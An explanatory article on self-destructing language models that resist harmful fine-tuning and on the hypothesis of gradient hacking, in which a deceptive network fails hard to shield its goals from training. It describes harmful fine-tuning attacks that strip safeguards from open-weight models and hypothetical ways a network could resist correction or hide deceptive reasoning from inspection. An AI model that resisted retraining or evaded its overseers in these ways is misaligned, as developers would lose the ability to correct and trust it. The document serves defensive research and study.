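# Self-destructing models and the idea of a network that fails hard when its goals are changed

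## What is a self-destructing model, and what does it mean to fail hard?

A self-destructing model is an AI model that its developers have prepared to resist further training toward a forbidden task, such as answering requests for help with a crime. If someone attempts that training, either the task stays hard to learn or the model loses its general abilities, until it guesses at test questions and writes nonsense. Researchers have proposed such models mainly as a safeguard for AI systems that anyone can download and change.

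An older, similar-sounding idea comes from AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. In this idea, a neural network protects its own goals from training by "failing hard", meaning that its performance drops sharply whenever training alters those goals. Alignment writers warned that a capable system might one day do this to its own developers.

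### How training changes a model

A neural network is a large mathematical function, and its parameters (or weights) are the adjustable numbers inside it. A language model has billions of them, and together they determine the probability it assigns to each possible next word or word fragment after any given text.

Training needs a measure of error, which is the loss. For language models it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of about 3. The gradient is a list with one number per parameter, showing how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. Gradient descent, the standard training method, then moves every parameter a small way in the direction that lowers the loss:

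new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of the move. For example, a model might have one parameter, currently 3, and multiply its input by that parameter. For the input 2, the right answer is 10, but the model outputs 6. With squared error as the loss (simpler than the logarithm), the loss is 16. The gradient is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16, so the loss falls as the parameter rises. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new parameter is 3 + 0.05 × 16 = 3.8. The model now outputs 7.6, and the loss has dropped to 5.76. More such steps bring the output close to 10.

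With a learning rate of 0.3, the same step moves the parameter to 7.8, the output overshoots to 15.6, and the loss roughly doubles. Aggressive training can therefore damage even a model with no defence, so an experiment on self-destruction needs an undefended model trained the same way for comparison.

The other complication is that the same parameters are used for more than one task. Suppose the toy model must also turn the input 1 into 3. It did this perfectly before the first step, but now it outputs 3.8, so improving on one task has made it less accurate on the other. The overlaps in a real network are much more complex, and training on one task often leaves most other abilities intact, but this isn't guaranteed. The newer self-destructing models rely on the overlap to make training on harmful material damage their other abilities as much as possible.

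Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on new data. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. In harmful fine-tuning, an attacker instead pairs harmful requests with compliant answers and uses gradient descent to lower the model's loss on those answers (the harmful loss, as opposed to the benign loss on ordinary tasks). Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, cite a case in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

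Attackers don't need to change every parameter either. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original model and trains a small add-on. A typical block of parameters is a square table of numbers, say 4,096 by 4,096, with nearly 17 million entries. LoRA adds to it the product of two thin tables, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together hold about 65,000 numbers, less than half a percent of the original. This saves enough memory that one person with one rented machine can fine-tune a fairly large model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how an earlier team used LoRA to undo the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for under $200 of computing.

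### Why open weights change the problem

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Most models loosely called "open source" are open-weight, since their developers publish the weights but withhold the training data and code. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* reports that more than half of the commercially available foundation models (general-purpose models that others build on) in 2025 were open-weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones.

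GPT-3.5 Turbo was a closed model, and the ten-example attack went through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, where the company still has a lot of control. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the customer chooses only the data. The provider picks the training algorithm and the learning rate, can filter what the customer uploads, and can repair the model afterwards. It can also withdraw a model after release. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o after outside testers found it excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which had more than three million downloads a month and which the company could not recall.

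Once a developer releases a model's weights, whoever downloads them controls all later training, including the data, the learning rate, the number of steps and the number of attempts. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a toolkit for testing how well models withstand such training. Its paper points out that the developer no longer has the control needed to protect the model during fine-tuning or repair it afterwards. The developer can rely only on protections built into the parameters before release, such as leaving dangerous material out of the original training data or training the finished model to keep its safeguards. Self-destructing models are an example of the second approach.

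Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) concede in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest models require serious hardware and expertise, so fewer people can modify them. But once one competent team strips the safeguards and publishes the result, ordinary users only need to download a file. Keeping the weights private doesn't reliably prevent this either. Meta released its first Llama model only to approved applicants, and it soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

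Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can at best make the job burdensome. Self-destruction is an attempt to do more than that, by making the attacker's own progress ruin what the attacker wants.

### A hypothesis and a defence

The best-known description of failing hard is in Evan Hubinger's post *Gradient hacking* (2019). Gradient hacking is his term for a network behaving in ways that influence how training changes it. The idea begins with a network that has acquired a goal different from the one its trainers intended. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which Hubinger co-wrote, argues that if such a goal reaches beyond the next training update, the network has an incentive to avoid modification, because its modified successor might pursue something else. Hubinger's example is a network that checks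 whether its goal still meets some criterion and performs terribly if it doesn't. Any small change to the goal would then raise the loss, so gradient descent, which moves parameters toward lower loss, would leave the goal unchanged. Below, "fail-hard protection" refers to this arrangement. It is a hypothesis about what some future model might do. EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* summarises a long discussion in which participants tried to construct a working example by hand and found no good one.

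By contrast, people have deliberately built self-destructing models. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues introduced the name in *Self-Destructing Models* (2023). They argued that developers should assume powerful models' parameters will eventually get out, and should make the parameters a last layer of defence. They proposed task blocking, which means training a model to be so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an attacker would rather start from scratch, while keeping it useful for everything else. Their method, MLAC, was meant to block a task without wrecking the model. In later methods, such as SEAM (Wang and colleagues), SDD and *CTRAP* (2025), harmful fine-tuning is supposed to degrade the model's answers or its general abilities. In later sections, "collapse" means this loss of general ability, down to chance scores or meaningless text.

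The term "self-destructing" is a slight overstatement, because a collapse destroys only one copy of the model. The attacker still has the downloaded file and can try again with different data or a lower learning rate, as many times as they have the patience and money for. So the defence works only if practically every way of making the model harmful causes it to collapse, and a high failure rate among attacks is weaker evidence for the defence than it seems.

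### Measuring harm and ability

Experiments in this field report two numbers, harmfulness and general capability, and neither means much without the other.

To get a harmfulness score, researchers give the model harmful test prompts and have a judge, usually another AI model, rate its answers. The scoring method varies between papers. Huang and colleagues list some papers that report the share of answers a moderation model flags, others that use a five-point rating from GPT-4, and others that search the answers for particular phrases. Wang and colleagues average a classifier's scores and express the result as a percentage. Hossain and colleagues use StrongREJECT, which scores each answer from 0 to 1 according to how far it complies and how specific and convincing it is. They also compared it with three other harmfulness tests on tampered models and found correlations between 0.54 and 0.71.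 That is moderate agreement, but not enough to treat scores from different tests as interchangeable, even after converting them to the same scale.

Capability scores are easier to interpret because most are average accuracy on standard tests. Wang and colleagues use four tests in multiple-choice form: MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), ARC-easy (school science), HellaSwag (choosing the sensible continuation of a passage) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions). Their undefended model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, averages 51.6%.

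The bottom of that scale is about 25%, the score expected from blind guessing on questions with four options. Even a model that can no longer write a sentence scores about this much, because the usual scoring method takes whichever option the model makes most probable. The useful range for this Llama 2 model runs from about 25 to 51.6, so a fall to 30 removes roughly four-fifths of its advantage over guessing. Such a fall barely shows on TruthfulQA, where the intact model scores only 30.1%. On MMLU-Pro, the harder variant that Hossain and colleagues use, questions have up to ten options, so guessing scores little more than 10%.

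An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and capable, and an attack on an undefended model can produce one. In one test by Wang and colleagues, the strongest attack raised the unprotected Llama 2's harmfulness score from 5.0 to 77.5, while its capability score fell only from 51.6 to 48.9. Both scores matter because a model with a low harmfulness score may be refusing or producing gibberish, and only the capability score distinguishes the two. A high harmfulness score can also mislead. When Hossain and colleagues dropped their requirement that capability survive the attack, some models appeared very harmful even though they had lost much of the competence that would make their help useful.

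Both teams therefore define a successful attack by harmfulness and capability together, but with different thresholds. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if harmfulness exceeds 10% and capability exceeds 30%. Hossain and colleagues count harmfulness only if the model's MMLU-Pro score has dropped by no more than a tenth of its original value. Applied to the Llama 2 average, that second rule would put the floor at about 46, so a harmful model scoring 40 would count as a successful attack under the first rule but not the second. The stricter floor is a reasonable test of whether a model is as good as before, but a model at 40 might still be good enough for someone with modest needs.

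A self-destructing model must also keep its abilities before any attack and after harmless fine-tuning, since adapting models to new languages and specialised work is a large part of why people want open weights.

The evidence on these models needs to show how reliably harmful fine-tuning triggers the collapse across different data, learning rates and training methods, and whether an attacker can recover the harmful behaviour without triggering it. In Hubinger's story, a network protects its own goal from the people training it. Here, developers are protecting a model's refusals from anyone who trains it later. It is not obvious that a sharp drop in performance makes these the same thing, and this is a conceptual question that benchmark scores can't answer.

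## How would failing hard protect a network's goals from training?

The fail-hard argument concerns networks that have a goal of their own and work out how to reach it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call such a network a mesa-optimizer. By their definition, it must search internally through possible plans or outputs and pick the ones that score best on an objective it explicitly represents, called the mesa-objective. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, Hubinger says that "mesa" is a Greek prefix meaning "below", the opposite of "meta". The training process is one optimizer, and the network it produces is a second one, a level below.

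The mesa-objective may not match what the trainers intended. In the paper's example, trainers reward an agent for reaching the doors in a series of mazes, and every door happens to be red. The agent might learn to look for doors or for red things. Both goals earn the same reward until someone puts the agent in a maze with blue doors.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that the incentive to avoid modification could also lead a more capable network to score well on the trainers' measure until training is over, then pursue its own goal. They call this deceptive alignment. It requires a goal that extends past the next update, some understanding of what the training selects for, and an expectation that the threat of modification will eventually end. A footnote adds that such a network would benefit from biasing the training process, for example by making itself more brittle to changes in its objective.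 The paper discusses this idea only in that footnote, and the main text beside it calls the analysis speculative.

### The ridge

Four months later, Hubinger's post *Gradient hacking* developed the footnote into a mechanism. The post uses a common picture of training called the loss landscape, in which each possible setting of the parameters is a place on a map and the loss is the height of the ground there. Gradient descent moves the network downhill using only the slope at its current place. Hubinger argues that the network therefore needs only a ridge, meaning a strip of higher loss between itself and the versions of itself with a different goal, and doesn't have to change where the lowest ground is.

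The check on the objective is supposed to create the ridge. Hubinger argues that it can because each number in the gradient describes a change to one parameter while all the others, including the check's, stay fixed. He concedes that if the network actually failed, gradient descent would probably just remove the check, so the strategy depends on never reaching that point. He didn't think this would be very difficult once a deceptive network had come up with the strategy.

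He worried that a deceptive network might evade inspection. Suppose developers have tools that can detect deceptive reasoning inside a network, but running them takes so many resources that they can do it only once, at the end of training. A deceptive network that knew this might steer its own training toward a version that behaves just as badly without the detectable reasoning. Hubinger proposes running the tools throughout training. In the comments he adds that deceptive alignment is the real problem, since preventing it would also prevent gradient hacking.

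The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked in a comment on the post whether the network would need some way to edit its own parameters. Hubinger said no. The loss depends on the network's outputs, and the outputs depend on how the network computes them, so the loss has different slopes around a network that computes differently.

### A check with a sharp threshold

Shah raised a more damaging question, which was whether the gradient would reflect that changing the objective leads to failure. If it doesn't, he wrote, a rule like "fail hard if the objective is changed" works less well. He said gradients mostly don't account for counterfactual behaviour, but allowed that in some setups they might.

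To illustrate the difficulty, suppose a single parameter w represents the network's goal (a real network, if it had a goal, would spread it over many parameters). The current goal is w = 0. The task loss is (w − 3)², so the network does the trainers' task best at w = 3. The check adds a penalty of 100 whenever w is more than 0.5 away from 0.

At w = 0 the gradient is 2 × (0 − 3) = −6, the same as without the check, because the penalty is zero there and stays zero for small changes. With a learning rate of 0.05, the first step moves w to 0.3 and the second moves it to 0.57, which is over the threshold. The loss jumps from about 7 to about 106. The penalty is just as flat on this side of the threshold, so it doesn't push w back. Training keeps moving w toward 3, and after about 30 more steps w is almost there. By then the network has lost its goal and also fails at everything. If the size of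 the penalty is itself a parameter, its gradient is 1 while the check is active, so training reduces the penalty too.

Shah also asked why gradient descent couldn't remove the computation behind the check. A commenter named Ofer answered that gradient descent removes logic only when the gradient points that way, so a network could protect a parameter by giving a very wrong answer whenever that parameter is even slightly off. This is a fair description of gradient descent, but the argument holds only if the gradient at the network's current parameters reflects the very wrong answer, which it doesn't when the threshold is sharp.

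Richard Ngo's *Thoughts on gradient hacking* (2021) reaches much the same conclusion. The gradient keeps pointing toward the threshold until the network reaches it, and because training moves in discrete steps, the network eventually crosses. Ngo expects it to bounce back and cross again until something else changes. Bouncing back requires the failure to produce some gradient of its own, so the check works slightly better in his version than in the illustration above. But his version still rules out Hubinger's idea of a commitment that the network never has to carry out.

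Making the failure random doesn't help either. Ngo considers an agent trained by reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards for its actions. The agent's chance of failing rises as its goal shifts, but training depends only on the rewards the agent receives, so the growing risk has no effect until the agent first fails.

### A check that fails by degrees

The obvious repair is to make performance worsen gradually as the goal shifts, so that there is a slope to push back. As an illustration, take the loss

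L(w, K) = (w − 3)² + K × w²

The first term is the task loss again, which is lowest at w = 3. The second term is the check, which is lowest at w = 0 and has strength K. The gradient with respect to w is 2(w − 3) + 2Kw.

At w = 0 the check's gradient, 2Kw, is zero, while the task gradient is −6, so w starts to move whatever the value of K. The check's gradient grows as w increases, and the two gradients cancel at w = 3/(1 + K). With K = 10, w settles near 0.27, less than a tenth of the distance it would have travelled without the check, so the protection seems to work quite well.

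But K is also a parameter, so training changes it too. The gradient on K is w², which is about 0.07 at the balance point. Because this gradient is positive, each step lowers K slightly. That lets w move a little further, which raises the gradient on K. With a learning rate of 0.01, w gets close to 0.27 in about 20 steps, and K then takes roughly 5,000 steps to reach zero. The second half of that decline takes less than 1,000 steps. (K has to stop at zero, since a negative K would reward the network for changing its goal.) Once K reaches zero, the check is gone and w can move to 3.

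Leo Gao's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* (2021) explains why the ridge fails. In ordinary training, the loss landscape of the whole network never changes, and the network's parameters only determine a position on it. A protective mechanism shapes only a partial landscape, the slice that remains if the mechanism's own parameters are held fixed. In the example, the slice with K = 10 has a valley at 0.27, and a network confined to that slice would stay there. But on the full landscape the valley floor slopes down toward smaller K, so training reduces K. Gao had hoped to build a mechanism whose parameters would not change, but came to think that this drift was a fundamental obstacle.

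A stronger check lasts longer if the learning rate is low enough. With K = 1,000, the balance point is about 0.003 and the gradient on K is less than 0.00001. At a learning rate of 0.01 the network never reaches that point, because the slope is so steep that each step overshoots. The value of w goes from 0 to 0.06, then to about −1, 21 and −390, and on the fifth step K falls below zero. If the trainers restart with a learning rate of 0.0005, the same check would last for tens of billions of steps. Real training often includes weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. At a typical setting of 0.1, it would halve K about every 14,000 steps.

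So the example doesn't prove that a smooth check must fail within any given training run. Gao also raises this problem, noting that developers often stop training very large models before the loss reaches its lowest point because going further is a poor use of computing power. Training could therefore stop while a network is still moving out of a dangerous region.

Ngo quotes a different defence, which Hubinger made in a comment on a draft of Ngo's post. Hubinger was mainly concerned about a deceptive network that already performs the task almost perfectly. He thought gradual failure would work for such a network, because it would only have to resist random drift and the general tendencies of the training method, not pressure from the task. In the example, this corresponds to changing the best value for the task from 3 to 0. Then w stays at 0, the gradient on K is zero, and only weight decay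 and random movements of w weaken the check.

Ngo replied that near-perfect performance is not very relevant, because advanced systems will face environments far too complex for perfect scores, and trainers can always set harder tasks. Hubinger and colleagues had already argued that when a deceptive network cooperates fully with training, its goal hardly affects its outputs, so training puts little pressure on the goal to change. If so, failing hard would mainly protect goals that were already fairly safe from training, which is another reason to discount this case.

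### Trying to shield the check

Once the check hurts the network's performance in training, training tends to weaken it. Ngo expects this pressure to reduce either the agent's commitment to failing or its ability to notice that its goal has changed. Much of the later discussion is about whether a network could protect the check from such changes.

One proposal, from a commenter on *Gradient hacking*, is redundancy. The commenter imagines a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs and contains two separate sabotage mechanisms. If the goal changes, one makes the network falsely detect a cat's whiskers and the other makes it falsely detect a cat's eyes. Either is enough to ruin the answer, so disabling just one wouldn't improve the loss. The gradient on each should therefore be close to zero, and training would leave both in place.

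The reply in that thread was that the two signals have to meet somewhere, and training can change the point where they meet. The saboteurs must also switch from inactive to active over some range of values, and the gradient isn't zero in that range. The same idea came up under Ngo's post, with both saboteurs reading a single internal signal. The reply there was that training would reduce the parameters that produce the signal.

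In the comments on EleutherAI's post, Gao gave a short mathematical argument against one version of redundancy. Let f₁ and f₂ be the outputs of two copies of a mechanism, and let C(f₁, f₂) be the function that combines them. To shield both copies from gradients while they agree, C must have zero slope in each input whenever f₁ = f₂. If both outputs change together, the result is g(x) = C(x, x). The slope of g is the sum of the two slopes, so it is zero everywhere and g is constant. Copies that agree therefore can't influence the rest of the network. The argument assumes that C is smooth where the copies agree, and the commenter who proposed redundancy objected that his version has no dedicated combining step. A later comment under Hubinger's post cites a 2022 paper with a construction of this general kind that apparently does block gradients. Even if it does, a person designed it, so it doesn't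 show that a network would arrive at one during training.

Participants at EleutherAI, a research collective that grew out of an online chat server, tried and failed to build an example in which one part of a network, the honest subnetwork, would do the task while another, the malicious subnetwork, pursued a different objective stored in the parameters. An enforcement mechanism would spoil the honest subnetwork's answer whenever the malicious one did badly on its own objective, so that training would improve the malicious one. This is more ambitious than protecting a goal, because it uses training to pursue one. But it met the same obstacle. Unless something protects the stored objective and the enforcement mechanism, training makes the objective easier until it is trivial, and disables the enforcement.

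The participants considered several ways to protect those parts. Multiplying a part's output by zero blocks all gradients to it but also prevents it from affecting anything. A staircase-shaped function, flat almost everywhere, would pass some information while blocking gradients, but it wasn't clear that a network could learn one or that it would stay stable. They also considered rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic, and making another part depend on the protected one. They thought the best hope for the enforcement mechanism was some fixed feature of the network's design, which wouldn't carry over reliably to other designs, though they didn't prove that no example exists.

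*Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that these failures follow from how gradient descent works. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter at once, each according to its own effect on the loss. If one part of a network makes another part give wrong answers, training simultaneously damages the first part, weakens its inputs and its connection to the second, and makes the second less sensitive to it. The prospect of a higher loss later doesn't deter gradient descent either, because the method uses only the slope at the present point. It sets off the tripwire and then trains away the consequences. The post contrasts this with genetic algorithms, which keep any random variation that happens to do better and so leave more slack in which a parasitic mechanism could survive.

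The author had tried for some time to build toy gradient hackers without success, and admits that a lack of creativity might be the reason. The post also lists ways real training departs from the ideal. For instance, developers usually cap very large gradients, so a mechanism with enormous parameters might take a very long time to erode. They also average the gradient over a batch of examples, and a mechanism could in theory have effects that cancel out within the batch. Conjecture thinks developers could spot most such tricks by monitoring the training, though probably not the batch trick.

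Experiments are scarce in this debate. One commenter on *Gradient hacking* recalls training a network to recognise handwritten digits but always misread one of them, something like a 3 as an 8, while also pushing the gradients on those digits to zero. The commenter hoped the error would survive later fine-tuning on correct labels, but the fine-tuning fixed it. The commenter admits to not trying very hard, so the result is weak evidence, but it supports the same conclusion as the arguments.

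### When a network influences its own training data

These objections are strongest for ordinary supervised training, where the data is fixed in advance and the network can't affect what it learns from next. Conjecture limits its conclusion to that case. In reinforcement learning, an agent's actions partly determine the experiences it trains on, so the loss landscape can change. Ngo suggests that an agent could leave itself messages that last from one episode to the next. A later version that read them would be more likely to continue the strategy, even after an update had pushed it away from it.

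Later discussion has moved in this direction. Ngo's *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples* (2022) includes models that leave themselves notes and models that generate data on which they later train, though Ngo worries that the concept may not prove very useful. Fiora Starlight's *Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?* (2026) discusses the pseudonymous writer Janus's suggestion that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus is unusually well aligned because it is a "friendly gradient hacker". In the proposed mechanism, the model talked itself into virtuous frames of mind, which reinforcement learning then strengthened. This doesn't involve a check on the goal or a deliberate drop in performance, so evidence that models can influence their training through what they write would not be evidence for fail-hard protection.

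### Tying the check to general ability

Despite the objections above, fail-hard protection might survive ordinary training if the parameters that implement the check also did work that the network can't do without. Training could then weaken the check only by making the network worse at its task. An early comment under *Gradient hacking* rejects the basic argument, then mentions this possibility and calls it even more speculative.

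The earlier example can show what such coupling changes. Suppose the task needs K to stay near 10 for some unrelated reason, and add a term for the damage done when it doesn't:

L(w, K) = (w − 3)² + K × w² + c × (K − 10)²

The number c measures how much the rest of the network depends on K. If c is 0.01, the added term slows K's decline, but K still falls to zero. If c is 0.05, K settles at about 9.1 and w at about 0.3, where the loss is about 8.15. The loss is only 5 at K = 0 and w = 3, but even the easiest path to that point climbs to a loss of about 9.2. This ridge exists on the full landscape, not just on a slice of it. K stops falling all the way to zero once c passes about 0.023, so a modest dependence is enough to preserve K here, but a slight one isn't.

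In Gao's terms, a network at rest there would be a convergent gradient hacker, one at a local minimum of the training loss that also suits its own goal. Gao doubts that this happens much in practice. Local minima become rarer as the number of parameters grows, because there are more directions in which the loss might fall. A two-parameter example therefore makes this protection look easier to achieve than it is. In a network with billions of parameters, other parameters could gradually take over K's useful work. The dependence would weaken, c would in effect shrink, and the check would start to erode again.

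For the tie to hold, the protection would have to come from the same general abilities that make the network good at its task, so that no change could remove the protection and leave the abilities intact. A link between a separate saboteur and something useful wouldn't be enough. Ngo makes a similar point when he says that an intelligent and determined agent might be hard to train out of gradient hacking. Many slightly different versions of the agent would agree that gradient hacking was a good idea and would watch for changes to their own thinking. Toy models do little to settle the question because a network small enough to build by hand has no general abilities from which the protection could arise.

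Ngo points out that when an agent first fails on purpose, its parameters are still close to where they were before it had the idea, so training could push them back. That would be harder if the agent was capable of the strategy before first using it, because training would have to remove the capability itself. Adam Shimi, who was looking for experimental evidence with Hubinger, raises another doubt in his review of *Gradient hacking*. Even if the protection works at one step, that step may slightly damage the mechanism, so it seems to need some way to correct itself to last. He thought this made lasting gradient hacking somewhat less likely but didn't justify dismissing it. *3 levels of threat obfuscation* (2023) also describes gradient hacking as harder than deceptive alignment, because the AI needs everything that deceptive alignment requires and must then find an effective way to use the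 design of its own brain.

Hubinger's original claim that failing hard isn't very difficult looks too optimistic if the check on the network's goals is separate from its useful abilities. If the two are tightly coupled, the argument is at least coherent, but nobody in this debate has shown a network that acquires such coupling through ordinary training. Developers who want a model to fail when someone retrains it have an easier job because they can deliberately train a dependence into it, as SEAM does with the gradients of harmful and benign tasks.

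## How did the first self-destructing model work, and did it destroy anything?

The first self-destructing model contained no such dependence. Henderson and colleagues at Stanford University presented it at a machine learning workshop in 2022, and in 2023 published a longer version that also reviewed policies for releasing models safely. Their examples of misuse included a government adapting a language model to identify dissidents, and an attacker adapting an image recogniser so that commercial drones can pick out targets. They named the models after mechanisms that keep an adversary from using a tool for harm, but their aim was less drastic than the name implies.

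### Taking away the head start

A pretrained model gives an attacker a head start because it has already learned a lot about language, so it can often pick up a new task from a few dozen examples. Task blocking aims to remove this head start for one harmful task. The baseline is a randomly initialised model, which has the same design but untrained, random parameters.

Henderson and colleagues measure what they call data cost by the advantage that the released model still gives:

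advantage = best score from the released model − best score from a random model

The released model and a randomly initialized one get the same number of examples of the harmful task, and each is scored after the best fine-tuning procedure the attacker can find. For instance, if 50 examples take the released model to 72% accuracy and the random one to 61%, the released model's advantage is 11 points. The team averages the advantage over several dataset sizes. An ideal self-destructing model has an average of zero or less. A negative average helps the defender little more than zero does, since the attacker can always discard the parameters and start from random ones.

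The formula uses the best procedure, so a defence gets no credit for defeating only careless attackers. The range of procedures tried loosely represents the attacker's budget.

An attacker with plenty of cheap data might teach the task even to a model with random parameters. In that case, the head start is the computing power saved. The team defined this saving as the computing needed to reach a given score from random parameters minus the computing needed from the released ones, but left this second measure for future work.

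A randomly initialised model is a reasonable baseline for a classifier but a poor one for a model that writes text. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a randomly initialised language model on 10,000 harmful answers, and its harmfulness score reached 0.86, compared with 0.74 for Meta's Llama 2 chat model after the same attack. The random model had only learned to mimic the harmful text in its training data, so we can learn little from this comparison about how much real help an attacker would get.

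### Training against a simulated attacker

An earlier method, adversarial censoring, attaches a small classifier for the harmful task to a model's internal features, then changes the features until the classifier fails. This removes information from the current model, but an attacker will train the model further, and two models that start out equally bad at the harmful task can learn it at very different speeds.

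Suppose a model outputs the product of two parameters, u and v, and the harmful task is to output 1. One version starts at u = 1 and v = 0.01, and another starts with both at 0.1. Both output 0.01, with a squared error of about 0.98, so a method that checks only the current error would rate them equally. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of gradient descent lowers the first version's error to 0.63 but the second's only to 0.97. The first version takes 7 steps to bring its error below 0.01, and the second takes 17. The second is therefore the better starting point for a defender, though it only delays the attacker.

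Meta-learned adversarial censoring, or MLAC, looks for starting points like the second one by simulating the attack while the defender trains the model. The model has a feature extractor, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and small output layers called heads, which turn those numbers into answers. The harmful task and the desired task each have their own head.

Each round of training begins with an inner loop. MLAC takes the current feature extractor and fine-tunes it on the harmful task for K steps, as an attacker would. It then measures how well the adapted versions do on a separate batch of harmful-task examples. In the outer loop, MLAC goes back to the parameters from which the simulated attack started and adjusts them to lower this quantity:

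desired-task loss − average harmful-task loss after adaptation

The minus sign means that the outer loop raises the attacker's loss. To do this, the method must calculate how a small change in the starting parameters would alter the outcome of the simulated attack. Researchers normally use this kind of meta-learning to find parameters from which a model learns new tasks quickly, but MLAC uses it to make the attacker's task harder to learn.

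In every round, MLAC also updates the simulated attacker's head and learning rate to minimise the harmful-task loss, so the defence doesn't train against a fixed and possibly weak attacker.

The original method for training a self-destructing model includes the desired-task loss because, without it, the outer loop could raise the loss on the harmful task by destroying the model's features altogether. That would ruin every other task as well.

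One more loophole remains when the harmful task has only two possible answers. A model can get a very high loss by recognising the right answer and reporting the opposite. If it gives the wrong label a probability of 0.9 every time, its loss is about 2.3, but an attacker who swaps the labels gets a nearly perfect classifier with a loss of about 0.1. MLAC therefore adds a calibration step before measuring the harmful loss, fitting a small linear adjustment to the model's outputs that makes the predictions as accurate as possible. This undoes any flipping, so the outer loop has to remove the information itself to raise the loss.

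### The experiment with biographies

Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small version of Google's language model BERT, to limit the computing needed. Their data were professional biographies labelled with the subject's profession and gender. They wanted the model to remain good at identifying professions but become hard to adapt to identifying gender. They used gender mainly as a demonstration, but noted that states could use automatic detection of demographic traits to persecute minorities.

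At first the gender task was too easy. A randomly initialized model could learn it to over 90% accuracy from only ten examples, so pretraining gave almost no advantage for the method to remove. The team replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their" so that the model had to rely on subtler clues.

The team trained the blocked model for 50,000 rounds and then attacked it with small samples of 20 to 200 biographies. Each attack searched through 50 fine-tuning trials with different learning rates, batch sizes, numbers of steps and frozen layers. To favour the attacker, the team let this search use the entire evaluation set, which a real attacker with little data wouldn't have. They repeated the search six times with different random seeds and samples.

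At every sample size, the blocked model predicted gender with nearly the same accuracy as a random model. Adversarial censoring appeared to have no effect once the attacker had fine-tuned the model. The number of simulated steps mattered a great deal. The team compared 0, 4 and 16 steps, and 16 were enough for near-random performance even though the real attacks ran for up to 1,000. Calibration helped modestly on average.

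The 1,000-step result is less impressive than it sounds, because an attacker with at most 200 biographies soon starts repeating examples. The experiment doesn't show what 1,000 steps on thousands of different examples would do. According to *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics*, real users run thousands of updates, which overcome defences built around short simulated attacks.

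The blocked model also identified professions better than an ordinary BERT-tiny that had seen only a few examples. The authors expected this, since MLAC trains directly on that task. The result shows that blocking one task needn't ruin another that the defender is actively protecting, but leaves unclear whether the model's other abilities survived. The authors also left open whether people could still fine-tune the model for other legitimate purposes.

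They also listed larger models and stronger attackers as future work, including attackers who train small add-on modules instead of the whole network. It was also unclear whether the blocking would carry over to related datasets, since the attackers' biographies came from the same collection as the defender's. The method also needs someone to define the harmful task beforehand and supply examples of it. Henderson's 2023 article for Stanford HAI, *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?*, calls the research "extremely nascent".

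### MLAC in a language model

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues later adapted MLAC to large language models in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), to compare it with their successor method, TAR. They wanted to block specialist knowledge in biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity, and measured that knowledge with four-option multiple-choice questions.

The results varied a lot by subject. In biosecurity, the MLAC model scored 31.2% before any attack but averaged 50.6% after fine-tuning attacks, so the attackers recovered much of the blocked knowledge. In chemical security, the score rose only from 29.9% to 33.6%. The defence also reduced performance on other subjects, where the three MLAC models scored between 36% and 49% and the TAR models scored between 55% and 61%.

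Tamirisa and colleagues trace the trouble to the outer loop's objective. The loss has no upper limit, so maximising it can make training unstable. Their version failed to train properly until they capped the loss at the value for a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary. They also found that a model trained this way learned to make the attacker's loss explode in the first few steps and let it stay low afterwards. MLAC's objective averages the loss over the simulated attack, so a very high loss early on can make up for a low one later, even though a real attacker cares only about the final model.

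### Why a blocked model hasn't collapsed

In the biography experiment, the blocked model resembled an untrained network on only one task. Henderson and colleagues tested profession classification on the blocked model itself but did not report how the attacked copies performed on it, so they had no evidence of collapse. They weren't trying to produce one, and came closest when they suggested that future work might hide "self-destruct triggers" in a network's architecture.

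The 2026 survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* discusses the method among defences that remove harmful information from a model. Wang and colleagues argue that the method remains vulnerable to intensive attacks because it doesn't tie the harmful task to the benign ones.

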